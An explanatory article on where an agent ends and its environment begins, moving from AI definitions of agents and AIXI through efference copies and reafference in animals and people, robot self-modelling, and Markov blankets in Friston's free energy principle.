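# The boundary between an agent and its environment, and the part sensing plays in agency

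## What separates an agent from its environment in the standard picture?

An agent is a system that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of a goal. The usual examples are animals, robots and some computer programs, though broader definitions also include bacteria and thermostats. An agent's environment is everything that a given description places outside it. Biologists, philosophers, control engineers and computer scientists all use both terms. Most of them take the boundary between the two as given, and begin by naming the agent and listing what it can sense and do.

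The laws of physics don't mark a boundary between an agent and its environment. The atoms of a cat obey the same laws as the atoms of the carpet under it. In *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl (2018) compares a volume of space that contains a human with one that doesn't. The same laws hold in both, yet the first is usually far more dangerous to be near. A theory of agency has to explain what sets such a region apart and where it ends.

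A room thermostat is a simple illustration of the standard vocabulary. Its thermometer is a sensor, a part whose state depends on the environment and can influence what the device does. Its switch is an actuator, a part through which the device changes the environment, in this case by turning a heater on or off. The thermostat also follows a policy, a rule that determines the next action, or the probability of each possible action, from the history of observations and actions so far. Its policy might be "on below 19 degrees, off above 21, otherwise leave the switch alone". Poole and Mackworth's textbook section *Agents Situated in Environments* treats the thermostat as an agent in this sense, with a preference for a pleasant temperature that its designer built in.

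That description puts the heater in the environment. An engineer could just as well count the heater as part of the agent and would predict the same temperatures. The heating element would then be the actuator, and the environment would begin at the warm air.

### Two definitions, both of which require sensing

The most familiar definition comes from *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. They define an agent as anything that "can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting on it through actuators. A person senses with eyes and ears and acts with hands, legs and voice. A program takes in keystrokes and network packets and acts by writing files or drawing on a screen. In principle, an agent's whole behaviour could be written as a table that gives an action for every possible sequence of percepts.

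The phrase "can be viewed" matters because Russell and Norvig offer the notion of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and everything else. They allow that a pocket calculator could be viewed as an agent that displays 4 in response to "2 + 2 =", but add that this would hardly help anyone understand the calculator.

Franklin and Graesser (1996) argued in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* that if receiving any input counts as sensing and producing any output counts as acting, then every program is an agent. Their stricter definition requires a system to be within an environment and part of it, to sense and act on that environment over time "in pursuit of its own agenda", and to affect what it will sense later through its actions. A thermostat qualifies because the heat it releases affects its thermometer. A payroll program reads the hours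 and prints the cheques, but it doesn't qualify because the cheques do not normally alter what it reads next, and it runs once and stops. The definition also makes agency depend on the environment, so a robot with only visual sensors is not an agent in a world without light.

Both definitions include sensing, but neither source argues for it at any length. Franklin and Graesser made their list by collecting examples of agents (humans, most other animals, mobile robots, software agents) and asking what they had in common, which included sensing. That is a fair way to describe a familiar class of things, but it cannot show that an agent without senses is impossible. Russell and Norvig also concede a case that doesn't fit their own wording well. They say that an agent need not perceive at all if its designer knows the environment completely in advance. Such an agent just acts correctly, though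 it is fragile.

### The interface and its symmetry

Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, give a formal version with very few assumptions. They begin with an interface, which is a pair of finite sets: a set *A* of possible actions and a set *O* of possible observations, each with at least two members. A history is a string in which actions and observations alternate. Then:

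- an agent is a function λ that takes any history ending in an observation and returns a probability for each action in *A*;
- an environment is a function *e* that takes any history ending in an action and returns a probability for each observation in *O*.

The two functions take turns, and their exchange produces a sequence of actions and observations that can run on for ever.

For the thermostat, let *A* be {on, off} and *O* be {cold, mild, warm}. After any history that ends in "cold", λ gives "on" probability 1. After "warm", it gives "off" probability 1. After "mild", it repeats the previous action, so λ needs more of the history than the latest reading. The room is the function *e*. After several rounds of "on", it might return "warm" with probability 0.8 and "mild" with probability 0.2, to account for draughts and open windows.

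This definition is looser than the textbook ones. It mentions no goal, and λ need not depend on its observations, so a function that always returns "on" still counts as an agent. But Abel and colleagues write that a machine whose inputs cannot influence its outputs probably lacks agency, and they define a measure, plasticity, on which such a machine scores zero.

The definition is also symmetric, as they point out in a short remark. Exchanging the sets *A* and *O* turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent. Both are functions from a history to the probabilities of the next symbol, so an interface fixes the boundary without determining which side is the agent. Mathematically, the room is as good an agent as the thermostat, with switch positions as its observations and temperatures as its actions. The symmetry is easier to accept when the environment is another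 player. In the same paper's example of Alice and Bob playing poker, Alice's actions are Bob's observations and Bob's actions are Alice's, and neither player is obviously the environment.

A goal is the obvious way to tell the agent from the environment. Marcus Hutter had noticed the same "nice symmetry" two decades earlier, in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), and he removed part of it by splitting the agent's input into an ordinary observation and a reward, a number whose total the agent is to maximise. He has the environment give the reward because humans will eventually be the environment of such a machine, and they want to dictate what is good and what is wrong. The designer stipulates this, but someone who comes across an unfamiliar system has no designer to ask. On Poole and Mackworth's account, whether an agent has purposes is a modelling assumption. It may suit one application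 to treat a drug-sniffing dog as pursuing goals and another to treat a dog as part of the environment. If they are right, the observer who drew the boundary also chooses which side to call the agent.

### AIXI and the Cartesian boundary

Hutter used this picture to build AIXI, a model of an ideal agent that theorists still use as a reference point. In AIXI, the agent and environment are two Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes. One shared tape carries actions from the agent to the environment, and another carries observations and rewards back. Each machine also has a work tape that the other cannot access.

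AIXI starts without knowing which program the environment machine is running, so it considers all of them. It keeps every program that would have produced exactly the observations and rewards received so far, given the actions taken. It weights each remaining program by 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so a program ten bits longer than another counts for 1/1024 as much. For each possible action, AIXI calculates the reward each remaining program would return up to some horizon, assuming it also chooses its later actions optimally. It takes the action with the highest weighted total, then discards any programs that the next observation contradicts. Hutter's later survey *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) explains that this elimination is how AIXI effectively learns. No computer can carry out the full calculation, which Hutter regards as AIXI's major drawback.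 He offers AIXI as a definition of the problem that artificial intelligence has to solve.

The assumption behind the private work tapes extends well beyond AIXI. Arbital's *Cartesian agent-environment boundary*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI alignment, describes a setup in which only sensory information enters the agent and only motor output leaves it. The name refers to Descartes, who held that mind and matter are separate substances. The entry gives two examples of events that violate the boundary. In one, a person eats a psychedelic mushroom, which alters the computations they think with, in addition to any effects on sight and hearing. In the other, an agent drops an anvil on its own head.

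In terms of tapes, the mushroom is a case of the environment writing on the agent's private work tape, which the model forbids. The anvil is a worse problem. In the model, a falling anvil can at most cause an unpleasant observation and a low reward, and then the next cycle begins as usual. A real anvil, as Arbital's *Cartesian agent* notes, smashes whatever is doing the computing, so no further observations arrive. Hutter discusses a milder case, a robot that works perfectly until its battery runs out. He describes the outcome as zero reward from then on, which still treats the dead robot as an agent receiving rewards.

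An embedded agent has no such protection. It is a physical part of its environment, which can change it in any way that physics allows. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) illustrate the contrast with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller, and he can hold in his head every game he might be playing. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no well-defined input and output channels, she is smaller than her environment, she can reason about herself and improve herself, and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her. Demski and Garrabrant trace a family of unsolved problems in decision-making and learning to these four features. AIXI is like Alexei in that it is separate from every environment it considers. Those environments are all computable and AIXI is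 not, so none of them can contain it.

Hutter also calls AIXI an agent "embedded" in an unknown environment, but he means only that the two interact. Franklin and Graesser came closer to Demski and Garrabrant's sense of the word when they required an agent to be part of its environment. Every known agent is embedded in this stronger sense, so the Cartesian boundary is an idealisation. This idealisation works very well for a chess program, because no move by the opponent can rewrite the program.

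### Measuring dependence, with coins

If nobody has specified an interface, an observer looking for an agent in a physical system has to rely on how the system's parts vary together. The tools for this come from probability and information theory, and examples with coins are enough to explain them.

Entropy measures uncertainty about a variable. For a variable *X* whose values have probabilities *p*, the entropy in bits is H(*X*) = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, because a guess of "heads" is usually right. A coin with two heads has an entropy of 0 bits.

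Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another: I(*X*;*Y*) = H(*X*) − H(*X*|*Y*), where H(*X*|*Y*) is the average entropy left in *X* once *Y* is known. Two fair coins tossed separately share 0 bits. If someone tosses one coin and lays a second beside it with the same face up, the coins share 1 bit. If that person lays the second coin the wrong way up one time in ten, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the coins share 0.53 bits. Mutual information is the same whichever coin is *X*, so it can't be used to tell which coin was the copy.

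Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, knowing one of them doesn't help predict the other. Suppose a bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 90 percent of the time and one that lands tails 90 percent of the time. Someone draws a coin without looking and tosses it twice. The tosses are dependent, because a first head raises the chance of a second from 50 to 82 percent, and their mutual information is about 0.32 bits. But if the person knows they drew the heads-heavy coin, the chance of a second head is 90 percent whatever the first toss showed. The same reasoning applies to the other coin, so the tosses are independent given the identity of the coin, and their conditional mutual information is zero.

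Extra knowledge can also make independent variables dependent. If you toss two fair coins separately, knowing one result doesn't help you predict the other. But if you then learn only that the results match, you can infer either one from the other.

### Questions that the single word "boundary" runs together

Where an agent ends may depend on a choice the observer makes. Two engineers could agree on every physical fact about a room and still differ on whether the heater is part of the agent.

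They may instead be asking whether the system itself registers a line between what it does and what happens to it, so that something inside it responds differently to each. Biehl ties the notion of an agent to this contrast, since to act is to make something happen. The simple thermostat registers no such line, because its thermometer rises in the same way whether the heater or the afternoon sun has warmed the air.

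Whether agency requires sensing is a separate question. The thermostat could be replaced with a timer that turns the heater on at six every morning and off at nine. The timer changes the room and serves at least its owner's purpose, and an observer can draw a line around it as easily as around the thermostat. Both textbook definitions exclude it because it receives nothing from the room, but the function λ can describe it.

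## How does a system tell what it does from what happens to it?

An animal's sense organs, like the thermostat's thermometer, don't show what caused a change. *Organization of an Ascending Circuit that Conveys Flight Motor State* gives the example of an insect's sensory hair, which bends both when a predator touches it and when the insect brushes against a stationary object. The hair's signal indicates that there was a disturbance and how large it was, but not where it came from. Crapse and Sommer explain in *Corollary discharge across the animal kingdom* that receptors in general respond the same way regardless of what set them off.

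Physiologists call sensory change that comes from the animal's own movement reafference, and sensory change that comes from anything else exafference. The terms go back to a lecture by Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt, published as *Das Reafferenzprinzip* (1950). Physiology at the time concentrated on reflexes, in which a movement follows a stimulus. In the opening passage, quoted by Hoffmann (2018), von Holst and Mittelstaedt started instead from the movement and asked what the nervous system does with the sensory input that the movement has just caused.

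A reflex called the optokinetic response made this question pressing. When the surroundings shift across an animal's eyes, the animal turns to follow them, which keeps its view steady. But the view also shifts whenever the animal turns of its own accord. If the reflex responded to that shift too, it would undo every turn. Flies and fish do turn, so something must keep the reflex from undoing their own turns.

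### Subtracting the expected part

The reafference principle works as follows. When a motor centre sends a command to the muscles, it also sends a copy of the command, the efference copy, towards the sensory pathways. From the copy the nervous system derives the sensory change that the movement ought to produce. It subtracts this prediction from the change that the sense organs register, and it treats whatever is left as an event in the world:

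residual = actual sensory change − predicted sensory change

When an animal turns its body 10 degrees to the right, a motionless scene slides 10 degrees to the left across its eyes. If rightward shifts are positive, the predicted shift is −10 degrees.

| What happens | Predicted shift | Actual shift | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| The animal turns right in a still scene | −10° | −10° | 0° |
| It makes the same turn while the scene moves 3° right | −10° | −7° | +3° |
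| Someone else turns the animal to the right | 0° | −10° | −10° |
| It tries to turn, but something holds it fast | −10° | 0° | +10° |
| It turns right with its eyes upside down | −10° | +10° | +20° |

The first two rows show ordinary movement. In the third, there was no command and so no prediction. The whole shift therefore counts as externally caused, and the reflex turns the animal back to the left, which is the right response to being pushed.

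In the fourth row, a command without a movement creates the illusion of 10 degrees of motion in a stationary scene. Hermann von Helmholtz encountered a similar illusion in the nineteenth century, in a patient with one blind eye and a paralysed muscle in the other. *Oculomotor proprioception and corollary discharge* recounts that the patient saw the world jump when he tried to look towards his ear, although the eye had not moved. Helmholtz concluded that the brain feeds the motor command back to the visual system.

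Subtraction is complicated by the fact that commands and sensations come in different units. A command specifies which muscles should contract, while the prediction has to be about what the eye or the skin will register. The sensations can also continue after the command has ended. *Reafference and the origin of the self in early nervous system evolution* (Jékely, Godfrey-Smith and Keijzer, 2021) gives the example of a fish that stops beating its tail and glides. Its muscles are idle, but water still streams past the flow sensors along its flanks, and the signal that damps those sensors during swimming can persist through the glide. Subtracting the command alone would fail here, because the prediction has to allow for the fish's inertia and for the water. Movement researchers call a mechanism that predicts the sensory result of a command a forward model.

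A residual is therefore only as reliable as the forward model. If the prediction is off by 2 degrees, the animal mistakes the 2-degree error for exafference, which is sensory input caused by something outside it.

### Flies and fish that turn in circles

In the experiment in the last row of the table, von Holst and Mittelstaedt rotated a fly's head by 180 degrees about its long axis, which reverses the left-right direction of visual flow. *A History of Corollary Discharge* (Fukutomi and Carlson, 2020) reports that as soon as the fly made a voluntary movement in either direction, it began to circle and kept circling.

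Von Holst and Mittelstaedt inferred from this result that the optokinetic reflex stays on during voluntary movement and responds to whatever remains of the visual signal after the fly's prediction is subtracted. If voluntary movement just switched the reflex off, turning the head upside down would have made no difference. Normally the prediction cancels the signal, so the reflex has nothing to respond to. With the head upside down, the prediction adds to the signal instead, and the reflex drives the fly further round in the direction it was already going.

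Roger Sperry reached a similar idea in the same year in the United States, working on swellfish. When he rotated one eyeball by 180 degrees and covered the other eye with foil, the fish swam in circles. He then removed parts of the nervous system to find which ones the circling depended on. Removing the balance organs, the forebrain or the cerebellum had no effect, but removing the part of the optic tectum (a visual centre in the fish's brain) that served the rotated eye stopped the circling. Sperry supposed that visual signals and a by-product of the motor command meet in the tectum, and he named the by-product a corollary discharge. Fukutomi and Carlson use that name for any motor-related signal that influences sensory processing, and keep "efference copy" for the narrower case of a signal that the brain subtracts.

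Neither experiment establishes subtraction, though. In the last row of the table the residual is +20, while without any prediction the reflex would receive the raw shift of +10. Both values are positive, so the animal would turn further right and circle in either case. Mittelstaedt himself noted in 1951 that the flies' behaviour required neither a copy of the command nor feedback from the muscles. A reflex loop with its sign reversed will keep amplifying a turn without either. Sperry's surgery has a similar weakness, since a fish with one eye under foil and no tectum for the other presumably has little vision left to drive a visual reflex.

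### Recording the signal

To settle the matter, physiologists had to find the copy of the motor command inside the animal. This is difficult because a moving animal gets information about its movement from both the command and the feedback from muscles, joints and skin. Experimenters can separate the two by moving the eye or limb themselves, which produces feedback without a command, or by paralysing the muscles and recording the command from the motor nerves, which removes the feedback. Some visual neurons in crayfish, for example, stop responding when the animal moves its eye, but Fukutomi and Carlson point out that they also stop when an experimenter moves it, so feedback alone could explain the effect.

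The clearest answer comes from the field cricket. A male sings by rubbing his forewings together, at over 100 decibels at the source, and his ears are on his front legs. James Poulet and Berthold Hedwig recorded from neurons in his hearing pathway while he sang. The neurons responded to the song, but they fired at a lower rate than they did to 100-decibel pulses when the cricket was at rest. Poulet and Hedwig then removed one forewing, so that the cricket made the singing movements silently. The auditory neurons were still inhibited in time with the wing movements. Finally, the researchers cut all the motor and sensory nerves except the auditory ones, which stopped any feedback from the wings. The inhibition still kept time with the singing commands in the severed nerve, so it had to come from the commands themselves.

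In *The cellular basis of a corollary discharge* (2006), Poulet and Hedwig then traced the inhibition to a single identified nerve cell, one of a pair in the cricket. The cell runs the length of the nervous system and connects directly to neurons of the hearing pathway, according to the University of Cambridge's *Corollary discharge mechanism during singing*. It plays no part in producing the song. When Poulet and Hedwig activated the cell, the auditory neurons became less active. When they silenced it during singing, the inhibition disappeared. The cricket's wind-sensitive neurons are also inhibited during singing, but not by this cell.

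This neuron's mechanism is cruder than the reafference principle. It dampens the hearing pathway in time with the wing strokes, whatever the source of the sound, so a rival's chirp that fell exactly on a stroke would presumably be harder to hear too. A cricket can tolerate this because each sound pulse is short and the next one comes only a few hundredths of a second later.

African mormyrid fish subtract the effects of their own electric pulses from what they sense. A mormyrid emits these brief pulses from an organ near its tail. It also has receptors for the very faint electric fields of worms and insects in the water, and each of its own pulses disturbs those receptors for about 100 milliseconds. If the fish blocked the pathway from these receptors for that long after every pulse, it would miss a good deal of prey. Curtis Bell worked with fish under curare, which silenced the electric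 organ but left the brain's command to fire intact and easy to record at the tail. He delivered an artificial pulse each time the command came. Neurons in the first brain region of this pathway responded strongly at first, but much less after several minutes. When he stopped the pulses, the neurons responded to the command alone, in a pattern that was roughly their first response inverted.

This result in a living brain matches the fourth row of the table, where nothing cancels the prediction. Fukutomi and Carlson call the inverted pattern a negative image. It faded once pulses no longer followed the command, so the fish's brain had learned the prediction and kept revising it. This is much better evidence for subtraction than any animal's circling.

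The same fish also show why the brain might keep some reafference. They find objects in the dark by sensing how a rock or a plant distorts their own pulses, so a signal the fish produces also carries information about its surroundings. In the pathway that handles this, the corollary discharge strengthens the response to signals that arrive about 6 to 11 milliseconds after the command. It helps because it marks when the pulse went out.

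### Tickling oneself through a robot

People can't easily tickle themselves, and one explanation is that they predict the touch. In *Spatio-temporal prediction modulates the perception of self-produced stimuli*, Blakemore, Frith and Wolpert (1999) tested this explanation with two robots. Subjects moved one robot's arm with their left hand, and the second robot reproduced the movement as a touch on their right palm. They rated this touch as less tickly, less intense and less pleasant than the same touch when a robot produced it alone.

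Blakemore and colleagues then delayed the touch by up to 200 milliseconds after the left hand moved. The hand's movement and the stimulus to the palm stayed the same, but the touch felt more ticklish as the delay grew. It also felt more ticklish when the robot changed the direction of the stroke relative to the hand's movement. They proposed that the tickle is proportional to the error between the predicted and the actual sensation. This error is the same as the residual in the table, but for a different sense organ.

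Movement reduces sensitivity to any touch on the moving limb, whoever delivers it, which could explain part of the effect. *Rapid learning and unlearning of predicted sensory delays in self-generated touch* distinguishes this gating from the attenuation of self-produced touch, which also occurs on a hand that keeps still. Gating cannot account for the result of the robot experiment, because the right palm was still. The paper also reports that the prediction is easy to retrain. After repeated exposure to a fixed delay, people attenuated the late touches and found the immediate ones more ticklish than before.

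In these experiments, a robot delivered the stroke. The subject's nervous system discounted it because it matched the subject's own command, and discounted it less when it came a fifth of a second late. So prediction draws a boundary between what the subject caused and what the subject did not, and that boundary can lie well outside the skin. Philosophers make the same point with the example of a blind person's stick. The distinction is also a matter of degree, since tickliness ratings rose gradually with the delay. Tickliness is an indirect measure, however, because a subject could find a late stroke ticklish and still know who was moving the robot.

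### A bodily self before brains

Flies, crickets and people all have brains that can route a copy of a motor command. Jékely and colleagues argue that the copy was a late addition and that reafference, the effect of a system's own actions on its sensors, is much older than the nervous system. Almost anything that both acts and senses produces reafference, so animals had to cope with it from the start and could also exploit it.

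Sponges have no nerves. They feed by pumping water through internal canals, and cells near the outlet appear to monitor this pumping by sensing the flow. When waste clogs the canals, the flow drops and the sponge contracts to expel the waste. *Trichoplax*, a millimetre-wide disc that glides over surfaces without muscles or nerves, has cells around its rim that each contain a small crystal. The crystal shifts as the animal tilts, and individuals that lack these cells cannot climb a sloping surface. Neither animal is known to compare a sensation with a command, but sensing helps each one guide what it is already doing.

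In some animals, the shape of the body serves the same function as a corollary discharge. The larva of the marine worm *Platynereis* swims by beating its cilia, and some of its flow sensors are at a point on the front of its head where the water stays still relative to the animal. The larva's own swimming should hardly disturb these sensors, so they can respond to currents from outside.

Jékely and colleagues use cases like these to build an account of what they call the body-self. A single cell has a membrane around it, and its internal chemistry coordinates what it does. An animal made of many cells has to establish this unity again on a larger scale. When one part of a soft body contracts, it pulls on the others, and stretch-sensitive channels in their cells can respond, so one part can sense another's action. An animal whose movement, sensing and physical form are integrated in this way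 can sense and act as a single unit. This organisation itself separates the animal from its surroundings, though the boundary is somewhat vague. Corollary discharge evolved later. It is widespread among bilaterians, the large group that includes worms, insects and vertebrates, and nobody has found it outside them. In animals that have it, neurons actively mark the difference between self and other.

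The evolutionary account is a plausible reconstruction more than a finding. Jékely and colleagues say that no living animal can stand in for an ancestor, and they describe the evidence for stretch sensors outside the bilaterians as fragmentary at best. *Trichoplax*, for example, changes shape quickly, but it is unclear whether the animal senses the change.

The theory also requires a body that moves and whose form links its parts, and this requirement seems to do at least as much to fix the boundary as reafference does. A thermostat has plenty of reafference, because the heater it controls warms its thermometer. Nobody would say that this marks the thermostat off from the room, since the loop runs through the air. The theory excludes the thermostat because it lacks such a body. Reafference still matters, though. Jékely and colleagues imagine an organism fixed to one spot, with a light sensor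 that only sets its daily metabolism. Nothing the organism does affects the light it will sense next, so this sensor, however useful, could never help to separate the organism's own effects from the world's.

*The Efference Copy Signal as a Key Mechanism for Consciousness* responds to them with a stricter requirement. It argues that sensing becomes felt sensation only where a neural circuit can combine the sensory signal with a copy of the command. This requirement applies to experience, so an animal could have a body-self in the earlier sense without meeting it.

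### The rubber hand

Sight and touch, as well as commands, provide evidence about where a body ends. Botvinick and Cohen (1998), in *Rubber hands 'feel' touch that eyes see*, hid each subject's left arm behind a screen and put a life-sized rubber hand in view. They stroked both hands in time with paintbrushes while the subject watched the rubber one. After ten minutes, many of the ten subjects reported feeling the touch where they saw the brush, and some reported that the rubber hand seemed to be their own. In a second experiment, subjects closed their eyes and reached under the table to line up a finger of the right hand with one on the left. After the illusion, their reaches shifted towards the rubber hand. Strokes out of time produced the illusion much less often.

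The subjects in this experiment never moved the hand, so no efference copy was involved. The usual explanation is that sight and touch changed together, as they normally do only when a person watches their own skin, so the brain treated the seen hand as the felt one. Psychologists therefore distinguish a sense of ownership ("this is my hand") from a sense of agency ("I moved it"). The rubber hand experiment concerns ownership, while self-tickling is closer to agency.

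Some people readily produce experiences that fit what a situation suggests, which is the ability that hypnosis draws on. In *Trait phenomenological control predicts experience of mirror synaesthesia and the rubber hand illusion*, Lush and colleagues (2020) found that, in a sample of several hundred, people who scored higher on this ability also reported a stronger rubber hand illusion. In related work, Lush described the procedure to people who had not undergone it, and they correctly guessed the usual pattern of answers. If subjects can work out what they are supposed to feel, their reports may owe more to suggestion than to any merging of sight and touch.

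Ehrsson and colleagues (2022) replied in *No specific relationship between hypnotic suggestibility and the rubber hand illusion*. They reanalysed the same data and argued that suggestible people give higher ratings in both conditions, even when the strokes are out of time. The standard explanation depends on the difference between the two conditions, which suggestibility did little to predict. Lush and Anil Seth countered that subjects expect to feel more when the strokes match, so suggestion would also produce a difference between the conditions.

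That last point seems right, but if expectation alone produced the difference, the most suggestible subjects should presumably show the largest difference, and they did not clearly do so. Suggestion probably inflates the reports, but the evidence does not show that it accounts for all of them. The illusion is weaker support than its fame suggests for the claim that a person's felt boundary can shift away from the skin. The robot experiments on touch support a related claim about causation, and their manipulation, a delay of a fraction of a second, is harder for subjects to guess.

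### Machines that have to find their own bodies

Engineers normally give a robot a description of its body. In *Is There Something Out There?*, Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal (2003) asked how much a system could work out without one, using only the commands it sends and the unlabelled signals it receives.

A system can first separate its body from the world by holding its commands fixed while the surroundings change. Signals that stay constant, such as those from joint sensors, carry information about the body, while signals that vary depend on the outside world. This method assumes that commands fully determine the body's posture, which is false when somebody pushes the arm.

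The second step counts dimensions, meaning the number of independent ways in which the outside-facing signals can vary. Let *p* be that number when the body moves in a still world, *e* when the world changes around a still body, and *b* when both change at once. Some sensory changes can come about either way. A cup looms larger whether it approaches or the observer leans in. Simple counting gives the dimension of this overlap:

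*d* = *p* + *e* − *b*

For example, a camera might slide along a rail, facing a lamp that slides along a parallel rail and can also brighten or dim. The camera registers where the lamp appears and how bright it is. Moving the camera changes the picture in one way, so *p* = 1. The lamp can shift or change brightness, so *e* = 2. When the camera and lamp are both free to vary, the picture still changes in only two ways, so *b* = 2. Then *d* = 1 + 2 − 2 = 1, and the system has discovered that it moves in a one-dimensional space. It has also discovered that its own movement can't produce or undo the dimming.

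For rigid movement in ordinary space, the answer should be 6, for three directions of travel and three of rotation. Philipona and colleagues recovered that number for simulated organisms without telling the algorithm what any sensor measured. But the count depends on what the body can do. If the camera has an adjustable iris, it can also cancel a change in the lamp's brightness. Then *p* = 2 and *d* = 2, even though the rail still has only one dimension.

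Soon afterwards, Bongard, Zykov and Lipson (2006) took up the problem with a physical robot. In *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling*, they built a four-legged robot that had no information about how its parts fitted together. It made a movement, recorded how its body tilted, and generated several candidate models of itself that would explain the reading. It then chose the next movement for which the models' predictions differed most, and discarded the models that predicted wrongly. It used the surviving model to plan a way to walk. When the experimenters removed part of a leg, the robot's predictions failed, and it revised the model and found a different gait.

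*Using Probabilistic Reasoning Over Time to Self-Recognize* (Gold and Scassellati, 2009) tested whether a humanoid robot, Nico, could tell itself from others. Nico first spent four minutes moving its arm and watching. For each thing it saw, it compared the probability of the observed motion under three hypotheses: the thing moved when Nico's motors ran, it moved on a schedule of its own, or it moved only by chance. Across 20 experiments, Nico classed its reflection in a mirror as itself and the experimenter beside it as another animate being. It did not mistake a person who copied its movements for itself, provided it had first seen that person move independently for about five seconds.

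Newer methods need far less setup than either of those robots did. Hu, Lin and Lipson (2025), in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, trained a robot's self-model from short stretches of ordinary video of its own movements. The robot used the model to plan its motion and to detect and compensate for damage. Li and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Diverse Robots by Inferring Jacobian Fields with Deep Networks*, recorded robots with cameras as they carried out random commands. A neural network learned to estimate how far and in what direction each visible point would move if each motor changed slightly. The method makes no assumptions about materials or built-in sensors, so it works for soft robots that are hard to describe by hand. After training, one camera is enough to control them.

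Such an estimate identifies what the robot's commands can move, which may not match the robot's physical body. The bolted-down base of an arm never moves in response to a command, so this test groups it with the table. A tool fixed to the gripper counts as part of the arm because it moves with every command. Nico classed its reflection as itself, although the reflection was not part of its body.

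All of these methods compare a record of commands with a record of sensor readings, so they don't work without the readings. A forward model can still make predictions, but the residual can't be computed. This is why people who have lost bodily sensation rely so heavily on watching their limbs. A timer that turns a heater on at six every morning has no way to sense the heater. If the heating element burns out, the timer keeps switching it on, and its internal state is the same as it would be if the heater worked.

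## Can statistical independence show where an agent ends?

A robot that learns its own body starts with records of its commands and sensor readings. An observer of an unfamiliar system has neither record and can only watch how the system's parts vary together. In the standard picture of an agent, the inside of the agent and its environment affect each other only through sensors and actuators. Someone who knows the states of the sensors and actuators should therefore learn nothing more about the environment by looking inside. The observer can look for a set of variables with this property, which statisticians call a Markov blanket.

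### A chain of three variables

For example, a noisy thermostat might have one bit of memory. The room is warm or cold with equal probability. The thermometer reads the room correctly 90 percent of the time, and the memory copies the thermometer correctly 90 percent of the time. The memory matches the room when the reading and the copy are both right (81 percent) or both wrong (1 percent), so it matches 82 percent of the time. The room and the memory share about 0.32 bits of mutual information.

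When the thermometer reads "warm", the memory holds "warm" with a probability of 90 percent, whether the room is actually warm or cold. Once the reading is known, the state of the room doesn't help predict the memory. The conditional mutual information is therefore zero, and the thermometer is a Markov blanket between the room and the memory.

In a leaky version of this device, warm air gets into the casing and affects the circuit, so that half the time the memory ignores the thermometer and copies the room directly, again with 90 percent accuracy. When the reading is "warm", the memory still holds "warm" 90 percent of the time if the room is warm, but only 50 percent of the time if the room is cold. The room and the memory now share about 0.42 bits of information, and about 0.06 bits remain once the reading is known, so the thermometer alone is no longer a blanket. If the leak acts through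 the temperature inside the casing, an observer could restore a blanket by adding that temperature to the thermometer reading.

The unleaky chain has the same statistics as two tosses of a coin drawn from a bag, with the thermometer in place of the coin's identity. But the coin's identity influences both tosses, while in the thermostat influence runs from one end of the chain to the other through the thermometer. A blanket found in the statistics alone therefore does not show which way influence flows or which side is the agent.

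Judea Pearl introduced the term "Markov blanket" for Bayesian networks, which are diagrams with one node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those that depend on it directly. *A Recursive Decomposition Framework for Causal Structure Learning* (2026) gives the usual modern definition, in which the Markov blanket of a variable *X* is the smallest set of other variables that makes *X* conditionally independent of all the rest. It consists of the parents of *X* (variables with arrows into it), its children, and the other parents of its children. These other parents are included because knowing a child can make its parents dependent, as with the two coins known to match.

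This recipe and the guarantee of a single blanket both depend on faithfulness, the assumption that every independence in the data follows from the layout of the arrows. A device with two thermometers that always agree violates this assumption. Either thermometer alone screens off the room, so there are two equally small blankets.

For Pearl's purposes, a blanket shortens a calculation and doesn't involve a physical boundary. A researcher picks a variable of interest, finds its blanket and ignores all the variables outside it.

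### Friston's four kinds of state

The neuroscientist Karl Friston applied the idea to living things. He divides the world into external states, internal states, and a blanket between them made up of sensory and active states. External states influence sensory states, which influence internal states. Internal states influence active states, which influence external states. External states don't act directly on active states, and internal states don't act directly on sensory states. His 2013 paper *Life as we know it* contains his best-known demonstration, a simulated "primordial soup".

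Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues describe Friston's demonstration in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*. Simulated particles drifted in a viscous fluid and affected their neighbours through mechanical and electrochemical forces, although a third of them couldn't affect any others electrochemically. When the system appeared to have settled, Friston recorded which particles influenced which and treated the record as a network. He then picked out the eight most densely coupled nodes and called them internal. Their parents, children and co-parents made up the blanket. The blanket particles surrounded the internal ones like a cell membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues remark that this is to be expected when particles only influence others close by.

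Supporters apply the same division at several scales. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes each cell of a body as having its own blanket, and the cells together as forming a larger one around the organism. Some cells play the sensory role in this larger blanket, some play the active role, and others are inside it. On this account, processes such as autopoiesis, in which a living system keeps producing its own parts, create the boundary, and the blanket is a description of it.

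Friston's larger claim is that anything that keeps such a blanket can be read as inferring its surroundings. The thermostat's memory illustrates the modest part of this claim. It matches the room 82 percent of the time, so an observer can treat its content as a guess about the room. Friston's free energy principle expresses the rest with a quantity called variational free energy:

*F* = *D*(*q* ‖ *p*) − log₂ Pr(reading)

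Here *q* is the estimate of the outside that the internal state represents, and *p* is the correct probability given the reading. *D* measures the gap between the two and is zero when they agree. The last term is the surprisal of the reading, which is large when the reading is improbable.

In the unleaky chain, a "warm" reading has a probability of one half, so its surprisal is 1 bit. Given that reading, the correct probability that the room is warm is 90 percent. If the internal state represents an estimate of 50 percent, *F* is about 1.74 bits. If it represents 90 percent, *F* falls to 1 bit, the lowest possible value for that reading. So a system that lowers *F* by changing its internal states is doing what statisticians call inference.

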